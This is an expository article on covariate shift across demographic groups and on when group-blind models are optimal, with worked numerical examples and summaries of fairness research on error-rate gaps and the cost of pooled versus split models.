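# Covariate shift across demographic groups and the accuracy of group-blind models

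## Covariate shift, with demographic groups as the domains

Covariate shift holds between two populations when they differ in how common various features are, but members with the same features have the same chance of a given label. Machine-learning researchers usually use the term when a model trained on one population must make predictions about another. The same relation may or may not hold between demographic groups, such as men and women, older and younger patients, or native and non-native speakers of a language. If it does, a single model without access to group membership can in principle be the best possible model for each group; otherwise, it may have to compromise between them.

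### From one population to another

In supervised classification, a computer fits a rule to examples with known answers. A lender, for example, has records of past borrowers. Each record holds features X, such as income and existing debts, and a label Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. Statisticians call the features covariates, which is where covariate shift gets its name. A learning algorithm searches a family of functions for one with low loss, a number that grows as the function's outputs move further from the recorded labels. The lender then applies the chosen function to new applicants, whose labels are still unknown.

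Standard theory assumes that past borrowers and new applicants come from the same population. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, say this ideal rarely holds in practice. Domain adaptation is the study of what to do when it doesn't. The source domain is the population that supplies the labelled training examples, and the target domain is the population the model makes predictions about. A common example is a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and applied to a new user, who receives a different mix of mail but mostly agrees with the others about what spam is.

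That example comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009), which defines a domain as a feature distribution paired with a labelling function. The feature distribution is how often each value of X occurs. The labelling function gives, for each x, the probability that a case with those features has the label 1. Either can change while the other stays fixed.

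The standard types of shift follow from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution of features and labels:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

With "src" for the source and "tgt" for the target, the definitions are:

- Covariate shift: P_src(X) ≠ P_tgt(X), but P_src(Y | X) = P_tgt(Y | X).
- Label shift: P_src(Y) ≠ P_tgt(Y), but P_src(X | Y) = P_tgt(X | Y).
- Change in the labelling function: P_src(Y | X) ≠ P_tgt(Y | X).

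A survey from 2026, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), uses the same three categories and calls the last one concept shift.

Label shift normally changes the labelling function. Suppose fever is three times as common among people with flu as among people without it, in both summer and winter. If 10% of patients have flu in summer, the odds of flu are 1 to 9 before anyone takes a patient's temperature. For a patient with fever, they rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If half of patients have flu in winter, the probability for a patient with fever is 75%. The chance of flu given a fever therefore differs between the seasons, even though flu produces the same symptoms in both.

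Researchers define covariate shift inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2011), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions and found one that required P(Y | X) to change, whereas the usual definition requires it to stay the same. Their own definitions add a causal condition: covariate shift applies only to problems in which the features determine the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift only to problems in which the label produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. The formulas above do not include that condition, though the direction of causation affects which of them is plausible in a given case.

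The covariate-shift assumption began in statistics. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) addressed problems such as sample surveys, where the observed covariates follow a different distribution from those of the whole population. Shimodaira weighted each observation by the density of its covariates in the population divided by their density in the sample. If people over 60 make up 40% of the population but 20% of the respondents, each older respondent counts double. Shimodaira showed that these weights are the best choice in large samples when the model is too simple to express the true relation between covariates and outcome, but that the ordinary unweighted fit is best otherwise.

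Ten years later, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) described the assumption as a central element of most work on domain adaptation and proved that it guarantees little by itself. In one example, evenly spaced points lie along a line. The source domain is every second point, all with label 0, and the target domain is the points in between, all with label 1. No point belongs to both domains, so the two labelling functions never conflict and covariate shift holds. Yet a simple cut-off rule that fits the source perfectly gets almost every target point wrong. The assumption restricts the labels only at feature values that occur in both populations.

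### Two groups in place of two domains

Now let the two populations be demographic groups, and write S for group membership, either 0 or 1. In the notation of Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, P_0 and P_1 are the groups' feature distributions, and the labelling function of group s is

y_s(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = s).

Covariate shift across groups means that P_0 and P_1 differ while y_0(x) = y_1(x) at every x. Equivalently, Y is independent of S given X, so once a person's features are known, learning their group does not change the chance of the label. In the lender's case, a man and a woman with identical records would be equally likely to repay, even if the typical records of men and women were very different.

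Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use "covariate shift" in this sense and compare it with other ways groups can differ. Under what they call outcome shift, the groups have the same feature distribution but different labelling functions. Under label shift, the base rate (the share of a group with the positive label) differs, but people with the same label have the same feature distribution in each group. Under presentation shift, the base rates are the same but the features of, say, sick people differ by group. Real groups can combine these differences. Among the cases Pfohl and colleagues study without selection bias, Y is independent of S given X only under covariate shift.

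Labelling disagreement measures how far two groups are from covariate shift. It is the average size of y_1(x) − y_0(x) over the features of one group, and it is zero when covariate shift holds across groups. It is also a separate term in the 2009 bound by Ben-David and colleagues on a model's error in a new domain. They did not assume it was zero, but they expected it to be small in practice. That expectation is reasonable for email users judging spam, but it may not hold for patients or borrowers.

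The practical problem also changes when the domains are demographic groups. In domain adaptation, there are typically few or no labels from the target domain. A lender or hospital usually has labelled records from both groups, though perhaps not equally many, so the difficulty is more in deciding whether one function can work for both groups than in extrapolating to an unseen population.

### Stable over time, or equal between groups

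Research on fairness uses "covariate shift" for two different claims:

- Stability between training and deployment: P_train(Y | X, S) = P_deploy(Y | X, S).
- Equality between groups: P(Y | X, S = 0) = P(Y | X, S = 1).

*Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the probability of an outcome given the features is the same across domains. In its example, one area has fewer female loan applicants than another, but applicants with the same features, including gender, are equally likely to repay in either area. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) treats data sources such as hospitals as the domains and describes covariate shift as independence between the outcome and the domain given all the features, including the sensitive attribute. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Havaldar, Chauhan and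 colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption and adds a special case, "asymmetric" covariate shift, in which one group's feature distribution changes after training while the other group's does not.

None of these assumptions concerns the difference between the groups. Women might repay more often than men with the same income, and stability would still hold so long as each group's repayment rate at each income was the same in both data sets. Conversely, if the two groups have the same labelling function and a recession lowers everyone's chance of repaying by the same amount at each income, the two functions remain equal to each other but stability fails.

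The claims do meet in a model that predicts from X alone. The quantity such a model tries to estimate is a mixture of the two labelling functions:

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = P(S = 0 | X = x) · y_0(x) + P(S = 1 | X = x) · y_1(x)

At some feature value, the chance of repaying might be 0.3 in group 0 and 0.7 in group 1. If the training data hold equal numbers from each group at that value, the overall chance is 0.5. If nine in ten applicants with that value later come from group 0, it falls to 0.34. The chance within each group has not changed, and stability in the sense of Rezaei and colleagues holds exactly, but a prediction of 0.5 is now too high on average. When y_0(x) = y_1(x), the weights drop out of the formula, so the share of applicants from each group makes no difference.

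The term "label shift" has the same two meanings. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) concerns changes in each group's base rate between training and deployment, with P(X | Y, S) held fixed. This assumption allows the groups to differ in any way in how the features relate to the label.

### Probabilities and decisions

A labelling function returns a probability because the features seldom determine the label. Of two borrowers with the same income and debts, one may repay and the other may not. Much of domain-adaptation theory assumes that each x has exactly one label. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticizes this assumption for ruling out label noise and unrecorded causes of the outcome, both of which are common in practice.

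A decision comes from comparing a probability with a threshold. Suppose that at some x the chance of repaying is 0.6 in group 0 and 0.9 in group 1. A lender who approves anyone above 0.5 would approve both applicants, whichever group's labelling function they used. Covariate shift still fails at that x because the probabilities differ. A lender who requires 0.8 would approve only the applicant from group 1, and a lender who sets interest rates by the chance of default would want to charge the two applicants different rates. Conversely, probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 are almost equal but lead to different decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

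Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, build a theory around this gap between probabilities and decisions. They let the labelling functions of two populations differ but require that, at every x,

(y_0(x) − 1/2) · (y_1(x) − 1/2) ≥ 0.

The condition requires that the two probabilities never lie on opposite sides of one half. It holds for 0.6 and 0.9, where the product of their differences from one half is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The motivating case is crowdsourcing, where experts answer a question correctly more often than members of the public do, but both do better than chance, so the likelier answer is the same in each crowd. The condition is weaker than covariate shift, and it protects only decisions made at a threshold of one half, whereas equal labelling functions give equal decisions at every threshold.

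### Group-blind, group-aware, split and pooled models

Logistic regression makes the differences between model types easy to write down. It computes a weighted sum of the features, w·x, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the function logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). The vector x includes a constant entry of 1, so the weights w include an intercept.

A group-blind model has the form h(x) = logistic(w·x), so it gives the same output for two people with the same features, whatever their groups. The developer may still use group membership during training, for example to choose the weights that minimize the worst-off group's loss.

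A pooled model is a group-blind model trained in the most common way, by minimising average loss over all the data. If 90% of the records come from group 0 and the rest from group 1, training minimises 0.9 times the average loss on group 0 plus 0.1 times the average loss on group 1. Where the groups need different model weights, the larger group has more influence on the result.

A group-aware model takes group membership s as an additional input: h(x, s) = logistic(w·x + c·s). The coefficient c shifts the log-odds of the label by the same amount for every member of group 1. This form cannot give a feature more weight in one group than in the other unless the developer adds products of s with the features.

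Split models have separate weights for each group, h_0(x) = logistic(w_0·x) and h_1(x) = logistic(w_1·x), and each is used only on its own group. Together they can represent any pair of logistic relations, but each is trained only on its own group's records. Pfohl and colleagues call the group-blind and group-aware types "subgroup-agnostic" and "subgroup-aware", and call splitting "stratified prediction".

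The choice depends partly on the law. Wang and colleagues note that treating similar people differently because of a sensitive attribute can be illegal in hiring, but can be legal and ethical in healthcare if it improves accuracy. In American lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act permits creditors to use an applicant's age if the use is fair.

### The low/high population

A small invented population shows how much two groups can differ while sharing a labelling function. Each person has one feature, which is either low or high.

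| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the low value | 80% | 20% |
| Share with the high value | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of a positive label at low | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a positive label at high | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Base rate | 20% | 50% |

The base rates follow from the other rows. In group 0 the rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20, and in group 1 it is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50. Positive labels are 2.5 times as common in group 1, although people with the same feature value have the same chance of a positive label in either group. The gap of 30 percentage points is the 0.6 difference in the share of people with the high value multiplied by the 0.5 difference in the chance of a positive label between high and low values. It comes entirely from the feature distributions, so a gap in base rates is not evidence against covariate shift.

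Label shift, however, does not hold here. Among people with a positive label, 60% in group 0 have the high value (0.12 out of 0.20), compared with 96% in group 1 (0.48 out of 0.50).

Even when the model omits group membership, the feature partly reveals it. If the groups are equally large, four out of five people with the high value belong to group 1. With low coded as 0 and high as 1, a pooled logistic regression on plentiful data has an intercept of about −2.20 and a weight of about 2.60, which reproduce the probabilities 0.1 and 0.6. These values are the same for any mix of the two groups. Split models have the same intercept and weight, and a group-aware model gives membership a coefficient of zero. The shared model gives the correct probabilities in both groups, even though its error rates differ between them.

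## One labelling function, one best model, unequal error rates

When two groups share a labelling function, as they do in the low/high population, that function is the best possible predictor for each group, but it may be more accurate for one than for the other.

### Why the shared function is optimal

Take squared loss, which is the square of the difference between the prediction and the label. Suppose a model predicts h(x) for everyone with features x. Among the members of group s with those features, a share y_s(x) have the label 1 and the rest have the label 0, so their average loss is

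y_s(x) · (1 − h(x))² + (1 − y_s(x)) · h(x)² = y_s(x) · (1 − y_s(x)) + (h(x) − y_s(x))².

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second is zero when h(x) = y_s(x) and positive otherwise. So y_s is the best predictor for group s at every x, and therefore on average over the group, whatever its feature distribution. If y_0 = y_1, the same h makes the second term zero for both groups, and a group-aware model or a pair of split models can do no better.

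Yes/no decisions work the same way. The rule with the fewest errors assigns each x its more likely label, which is the same across groups that have equal labelling functions.

The proof assumes that the model type can represent the shared function and that there is enough data to find it. Under those conditions, knowing group membership does not improve predictions. Pfohl and colleagues derived the same result and checked it by simulation. In their covariate-shift case, one feature follows a bell curve centred on −2 in one group and on 0 in the other, and both groups have the same logistic labelling function. They trained models on 50,000 simulated people and tested them on 20,000 more. Adding group membership did not improve the predicted probabilities in this case, but it generally did when the labelling functions differed.

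The one exception was when the groups' feature distributions barely overlapped. Group membership then did not help, even though the labelling functions differed. The features nearly determine the group in this case, so a flexible group-blind model can learn one function for the feature values typical of group 0 and another for those typical of group 1. Finding that group membership does not improve a model therefore does not prove covariate shift.

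Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out an odd consequence of the optimality result. If group membership has no predictive value, a developer could in theory train a model on white men alone and use it for everyone. They see a tension in asking for both representative training data and models that ignore group membership, since representative data often matter most when membership is informative. They add that, in practice, the training data must still cover the feature values found in other groups, and that it is hard to check that the model works for those groups without data on their members.

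### Unequal errors from equal labelling functions

The best yes/no rule for the low/high population is "yes" at high, where the chance of a positive label is 0.6, and "no" at low, where it is 0.1. In either group, this rule is wrong about 40% of the people at high and 10% of the people at low. But most of group 1 is at high and most of group 0 is at low, which produces very different totals:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
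|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 16% | 34% |
| False positive rate ("yes" among people with a negative label) | 10% | 64% |
| False negative rate ("no" among people with a positive label) | 40% | 4% |
| Positive labels among people who get a "yes" | 60% | 60% |

Let e(x) be the chance that the rule is wrong about a person with features x. Under covariate shift, a group-blind rule has the same e(x) in both groups, so the gap in error rates depends only on where the groups' members are:

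Err_1 − Err_0 = Σ_x (P_1(x) − P_0(x)) · e(x) = (0.2 − 0.8) · 0.1 + (0.8 − 0.2) · 0.4 = 0.18.

Closing this gap with a group-blind rule would raise the error rate from 16% to 40% for group 0 and from 34% to 40% for group 1. The two groups' error rates are equal only if the rule is wrong equally often at low and at high, and every rule is wrong at least 40% of the time at high. The developer would therefore have to give a "yes" to 37.5% of the people at low, chosen at random, to raise the error rate there to 40%.

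According to Pfohl and colleagues, an optimal group-blind model is calibrated within each group under covariate shift. Among people with a predicted probability of 0.6, 60% have a positive label, whichever group they belong to. But people with the same label do not generally have the same distribution of scores across groups, which is why the false negative rates in the table differ. Under label shift, any group-blind model has equal error rates given the label, but even the best one is not calibrated within each group. Pfohl and colleagues examine six kinds of difference between groups, and optimal prediction does not guarantee equal average performance under any of them.

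Under covariate shift, the gap disappears when an evaluator compares people with the same features. If the evaluator reweights group 0 so that 80% of it is at high, its error rate becomes 34%, the same as group 1's. Pfohl and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test of covariate shift, but they warn that a bad model can pass it. For example, a rule that predicts "yes" at low and "no" at high is wrong 90% of the time at low and 60% of the time at high in both groups, so the comparison would find no difference between them.

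### A bound on the accuracy gap

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, bound the gap in error rates for any group-blind yes/no rule h, without assuming covariate shift. Their bound uses the following quantities:

- h_s*(x) is the likelier label at x in group s.
- n_s, the noise, is the error rate of h_s* on group s. No rule based on X can do better.
- d_TV(P_0, P_1) is the total variation distance between the feature distributions, the largest difference in probability that they give to any event.
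- D_s is the share of group s for whom h_0* and h_1* give different answers.

The theorem is

|Err_0(h) − Err_1(h)| ≤ n_0 + n_1 + d_TV(P_0, P_1) + min(D_0, D_1).

The proof replaces the two error rates, step by step, with quantities that are easier to compare.

1. In each group, replace every person's actual label with h_s*(x). This changes the labels of a share n_s of the group, so the error rate of h changes by at most n_s. Over both groups, the gap changes by at most n_0 + n_1.
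2. Each group now has its own optimal rule as the standard. In group 0, use h_1* as the standard in place of h_0*. The two differ for a share D_0 of the group, so the gap changes by at most D_0.
3. What remains is the difference between the share of group 0 and the share of group 1 for whom h and h_1* disagree. This is the probability of a single event under two feature distributions, so the difference is at most d_TV(P_0, P_1).

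Adding the three amounts gives the bound with D_0. Changing the standard in group 1 instead gives the bound with D_1, and the smaller of the two bounds applies.

For the best rule in the low/high population, the noise terms are 0.16 and 0.34, the total variation distance is 0.60, and the optimal rules agree everywhere. The bound is 0.50 + 0.60 + 0 = 1.10. Since two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, the bound gives no information about the true gap of 0.18.

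The bound is so loose partly because it adds the two groups' noise, although noise that both groups share cannot create a gap. Under covariate shift, the noise terms are unnecessary because the earlier sum over x is at most the total variation distance times the difference between the largest and smallest values of e(x). In the example, that product is 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, which is exactly the true gap.

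Without covariate shift, the noise terms are needed. Suppose two groups have identical feature distributions, but the chance of a positive label is 0.6 for everyone in one group and 0.9 for everyone in the other. Predicting a positive label for everyone is optimal in both groups, so the last two terms of the bound are zero, but the error rates are 40% and 10%. Zhao and Gordon's last term compares decisions, so it can be zero even when there is labelling disagreement.

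Zhao and Gordon use the theorem to argue for transforming the features until the groups' distributions match, provided the noise is low and the optimal rules are close. They also prove that this lowers accuracy when base rates differ. A later paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (Chi, Tian and colleagues, 2021), instead bounds the gap in squared error using the distance between the groups' label distributions. For the low/high population, with labels of 0 and 1, the first term of that bound alone is 2.4, while the actual gap under the best predicted probabilities is 0.09.

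### Noise, bias and variance

An exact account of the gap comes from Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* They imagine running the same learning algorithm on many random training sets and split each group's average loss into three parts. Noise N_s is the loss that remains even for the optimal predictor. Bias B_s is the loss from the difference between the algorithm's typical prediction and the optimal one. Variance V_s comes from the scatter of individual models around that typical prediction. The gap between the groups is then

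|(N_0 − N_1) + (B_0 − B_1) + (V_0 − V_1)|.

Each part is a plain average over the group for squared loss, but the formula for error rates needs extra weights because a random change to a wrong prediction can make it right.

The best rule in the low/high population has no bias or variance, so its gap of 18 percentage points comes entirely from noise. More generally, Chen and colleagues note that an optimal model can have unequal error rates when outcomes are noisier at some feature values than at others, even if group membership adds no information beyond the features. They prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected loss across them unless the developer adds information or accepts more bias or variance than the optimal model has. Answering "yes" at random to people at low is one way to add bias or variance.

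A more flexible model can reduce bias, more training examples can reduce variance, and only new features can reduce noise.

The smaller group need not have higher variance, however. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses a linear predictor shared by both groups. Both are therefore subject to the same errors in its estimated weights, but the resulting prediction errors depend on the features. If the weight on a feature is off by 0.1, the prediction is off by 0.1 for a person whose feature value is 1 and by 0.5 for a person whose value is 5. When the relevant feature statistics are the same in both groups, the expected prediction error due to the weights is also the same, even if one group supplied fewer examples. Under covariate shift, the groups have different feature distributions, so the same error in the weights can cause larger prediction errors for one group.

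Chen and colleagues applied their decomposition to a census data set of 32,561 people, predicting whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. Their model did not use gender, yet its error rate was about 8.5 percentage points (± 6.9) higher for men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%, but they extrapolated that gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain with unlimited data. One estimate of the lowest achievable error rate was 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. This suggests that much of the gap comes from noise, although such estimates depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the data.

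### Is the gap unfair?

Chen and colleagues assume that a difference in loss between groups is discriminatory, and then look for its source. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) reject that assumption in an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They argue that fairness depends on whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to everyone at the margin, where the benefits and drawbacks of a decision balance. Error rates also depend on people far from the margin, so they are affected by how risk varies within each group. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

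Corbett-Davies and colleagues' main example is screening for diabetes. Using survey data on about 15,000 American adults, they estimate each person's risk from age, body mass index and race, and apply a published proposal to screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%. At this threshold, the false positive rate is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans. To screen equal shares of the two groups, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans. They would then miss some Asian patients at relatively high risk and test some White patients who have little to gain. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every set of group risk distributions with densities, the best policy has unequal false positive rates. The proof does not require covariate shift, and the diabetes model uses race as a feature.

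The same view appears in medical research. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) introduces the "unfairness tree", a method for finding subgroups in which a clinical model performs differently, but recommends treating the method's findings as signs of differential performance rather than of unfairness.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that a higher false positive rate for one group does not mean the features are less informative for that group, and that equal rates can result from worse prediction. Among criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. A model of this outcome had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants, but it ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. The chance that a rearrested defendant had a higher score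 than one who was not rearrested was 0.76 among Black defendants and 0.75 among white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately blurred the scores of Black defendants until the false positive rates were equal. By then, that chance had fallen to 0.57 among Black defendants, barely better than a coin toss.

This is a strong argument against using false positive rates to judge features, but it does not show that the population fixes the accuracy gap. Suppose a new test divides the people with the high feature value in the low/high population, and works identically in both groups. It is positive for 62.5% of them, who have a 0.9 chance of a positive label, and negative for the rest, who have a 0.1 chance. The base rates do not change. The best rule is now wrong 10% of the time at every feature value, so the error rate falls to 10% in both groups and the accuracy gap disappears, as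 Chen and colleagues would hope. The false positive rates still differ, at 1.6% in group 0 and 10% in group 1, because positive labels are more common in group 1.

Differences in base rates also cannot explain every gap in error rates. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, error rates differed considerably between Hispanic and Black patients, even though their death rates were similar (10.3% and 10.9%). Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Chen and colleagues suggest using clusters of patients like this one to decide where to collect more features or examples. Chi and colleagues object that collecting more data can be slow, expensive or impossible in fields such as education and autonomous driving.

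Both sides still have reason to care which features a developer leaves out. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants and scores everyone by postcode alone. Within each postcode, Black and white applicants default equally often, so covariate shift holds and the scores are calibrated for both groups. But Black applicants tend to live in postcodes with high default rates, so the bank rejects nearly all of them, including many whose income and credit history would have shown they were likely to repay.

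## The cost of a group-blind model when labelling functions differ

If the labelling functions differ at a feature value that occurs in both groups, a group-blind model's prediction there is wrong for at least one of the groups. The loss depends on how large the difference is and on how many members of each group have that value.

### What a pooled model learns

Let π_s be group s's share of the population. Among people with features x, its share is

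q_s(x) = π_s · P_s(x) / (π_0 · P_0(x) + π_1 · P_1(x)).

Under squared loss, a prediction h(x) costs group s an extra (h(x) − y_s(x))² on top of the noise that no model can remove. A pooled model minimises the average of this excess over everyone at x:

q_0(x) · (h(x) − y_0(x))² + q_1(x) · (h(x) − y_1(x))².

Setting the derivative with respect to h(x) to zero gives

h(x) = q_0(x) · y_0(x) + q_1(x) · y_1(x).

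This weighted average is P(Y = 1 | X = x), and a pooled model learns it given enough data and a flexible enough model type. Minimizing log loss, the usual loss for training logistic regression, gives the same average. Pfohl and colleagues use the formula for any number of groups.

Subtracting each labelling function from the prediction shows who bears the error:

h(x) − y_0(x) = q_1(x) · (y_1(x) − y_0(x))
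y_1(x) − h(x) = q_0(x) · (y_1(x) − y_0(x))

At a given x, each group's error is the gap between the labelling functions multiplied by the other group's share of the people there. If group 0 makes up 90% of the people at x, the prediction is off by a tenth of the gap for group 0 and nine tenths for group 1.

At x, the model overestimates the chance of a positive label for the group with the lower chance and underestimates it for the other. For example, according to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), gender-blind tools for predicting reoffending tend to overestimate the risk for women and underestimate it for men. Courts that rely on these tools may jail women who are much less likely to reoffend than their scores indicate.

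### The low/high population with unequal labelling functions

Suppose group 1's chance of a positive label in the low/high population rises from 0.1 to 0.4 at low and from 0.6 to 0.9 at high. Everything else stays the same, so 80% of group 0 is still at low and 80% of group 1 at high. The labelling disagreement is now 0.3, whether we average over group 0's features or group 1's.

| | Low | High |
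|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive label, group 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a positive label, group 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Pooled prediction, groups of equal size | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Pooled prediction, group 1 is 10% of the population | 0.11 | 0.69 |

With groups of equal size, group 1 makes up 20% of the people at low, so the pooled prediction there is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. For group 0, the prediction is too high by 0.06 at low and by 0.24 at high, which gives an average excess squared loss of

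0.8 × 0.06² + 0.2 × 0.24² = 0.0144.

Group 1 has the same excess, because its errors are the mirror image of group 0's. The noise in this example is 0.12 in each group, so the pooled model raises each group's squared loss by 12%, from 0.12 to 0.1344.

If both groups had the same feature distribution, each would make up half of the people at every feature value. Every prediction would be off by 0.15, and the excess would be 0.15² = 0.0225. The actual excess is lower because most people at each feature value belong to one group, and the prediction is close to that group's labelling function.

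If group 1 is instead 10% of the population, it makes up about 3% of the people at low and 31% of those at high, so both predictions move towards group 0's probabilities. The excess loss becomes about 0.052 for group 1 and 0.002 for group 0. Group 1's excess is more than three times what it was with equal group sizes, although nothing about its members has changed.

### The benefit of splitting

Wang and colleagues define the benefit of splitting as the worst-off group's loss under the best group-blind model minus the worst-off group's loss under the best split models:

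ε_split = min_h max_s L_s(h) − max_s min_h L_s(h).

In the first term, the developer chooses one function h for everyone, and the higher group loss determines the result. In the second, the developer chooses the best function for each group before comparing their losses. The minimum is taken over every possible function from features to probabilities, and the calculation assumes the distributions are known.

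For their main results, Wang and colleagues measure a model's distance from the labelling function rather than from the actual labels. Under squared loss, L_s(h) is the average of (h(x) − y_s(x))² over group s, and under absolute loss it is the average of |h(x) − y_s(x)|. Split models can use y_0 and y_1, so their loss is zero, and the benefit of splitting equals the worst-off group's excess loss under the best group-blind model.

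Comparing ordinary losses can hide the cost of a group-blind model. Suppose two groups have the same features, and everyone in group 0 has a 0.5 chance of a positive label, compared with 0.9 in group 1. With split models, the ordinary squared losses are 0.25 and 0.09. A group-blind model that predicts 0.5 for everyone leaves group 0's loss at 0.25 and raises group 1's to 0.25. The worst-off group's loss is 0.25 either way, so splitting appears to have no benefit, even though group 1's loss has nearly tripled. When loss is measured against the labelling functions, the benefit is 0.04. In line with this, Wang and colleagues' lower bound for ordinary log loss subtracts half the difference between the groups' noise.

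*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) also compares each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group, because this minimum can differ between patients who have had different medical tests.

### The exact cost under squared loss

Wang and colleagues' Lemma 2 gives the benefit of splitting exactly. For features with separate values, the squared-loss version is

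ε_split = max_ω Σ_x [ω(1 − ω) · P_0(x) · P_1(x) / (ωP_0(x) + (1 − ω)P_1(x))] · (y_1(x) − y_0(x))²,

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1.

The derivation first replaces the larger of the two groups' losses with the maximum over ω of a weighted average, ωL_0(h) + (1 − ω)L_1(h). The two are equal because the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the larger loss. A min-max theorem then allows the minimization over h to be done first, for each ω, followed by the maximization over ω. For a fixed ω, the best h is the pooled average from before, with ω in place of group 0's population share. Substituting this h into the weighted loss gives the formula.

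The squared difference on the right is the disagreement at x. The factor in square brackets measures how much the groups overlap there. It is zero if either group is absent, since the model can then use the other group's labelling function without adding error. In the low/high example with ω = ½, the factor is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.08 at each feature value. The total is (0.08 + 0.08) × 0.3² = 0.0144, which matches the earlier calculation. By symmetry, no other weight gives a higher value.

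A pooled model sets ω to group 0's share of the population, whereas the best model for the worst-off group uses the ω that maximises the formula. Whenever the cost is positive, that ω gives the two groups equal excess loss. If group 1 is 10% of the population, the developer can reach this ω by counting each group 1 record nine times. Both groups then have an excess loss of 0.0144, compared with 0.052 for group 1 and 0.002 for group 0 in the pooled model. The population average rises from about 0.007 to 0.0144.

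Absolute loss has its own formula, which simplifies to

ε_split = max_ω Σ_x min(ωP_0(x), (1 − ω)P_1(x)) · |y_1(x) − y_0(x)|.

Here the best prediction at x is the value of the labelling function for whichever group has the larger weighted share, rather than an average. In the example, the model predicts 0.1 at low and 0.9 at high. It is right for 80% of each group and off by 0.3 for the rest, so its average error is 0.06.

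Lemma 2 also covers excess log loss, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. The cost is then the information that group membership adds about the label once the features are known, at the mix of groups that maximizes it. Equivalently, it is how much better the features and label together distinguish the groups than the features alone do. In the example, the cost is about 0.065 bits per person.

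### Bounds that separate disagreement from overlap

The exact formulas combine the labelling functions and the feature distributions at every x. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives bounds that separate the two. Write Δ(x) for y_1(x) − y_0(x), and E_s for an average over group s's features. For absolute loss, the upper bound is the smaller of

- ½ · max_s E_s|Δ|
- min_s √(E_s[Δ²]) · √(1 − d_TV(P_0, P_1)).

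The proof uses a particular group-blind model to derive each expression. Predicting the midpoint of the two labelling functions gives each group an error equal to half the functions' average disagreement in that group, which yields the top expression. The other expression comes from the pooled prediction with equal group weights, and it shrinks to zero as the total variation distance d_TV approaches 1, meaning the overlap disappears.

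The lower bound starts from half the disagreement and subtracts a penalty for imperfect overlap:

½ · max_s { E_s|Δ| − √(E_s[Δ²]) · d_s }.

Here d_s is Marton's divergence, which depends only on feature values that are more common in group s than in the other group. It is 0 when the feature distributions are identical and 1 when they have no values in common. In the low/high example, d_s is about 0.67, and the true cost of 0.06 lies between the bounds of 0.049 and 0.15.

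For squared loss, the upper bound replaces Δ² with Δ⁴ under the square root, and half the average absolute difference with a quarter of the average squared difference. The lower bound is

max_s [ E_s|Δ| / (√(1 + χ²(P_s, P_{1−s})) + 1) ]².

The chi-square divergence χ² is zero when the feature distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. In the example, the lower bound is 0.0115, the true value is 0.0144, and the upper bound is 0.0225. Unlike the lower bound for absolute loss, this lower bound stays above zero as long as there is some disagreement between the labelling functions and the divergence is finite.

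### Three limiting cases

**Equal labelling functions.** Under covariate shift across groups, every difference in the formulas is zero, and so is the cost.

If the two groups have the same feature distribution (P_0 = P_1), a model cannot infer group membership from the features. Under absolute loss, the cost is then exactly half the labelling disagreement. At any x, the distances from a prediction to y_0(x) and y_1(x) add up to at least |y_1(x) − y_0(x)|. Averaged over the shared feature distribution, the two groups' losses therefore add up to at least the labelling disagreement, so at least one group's loss is at least half of it. Predicting the midpoint between y_0(x) and y_1(x) gives each group a loss of exactly half the disagreement.

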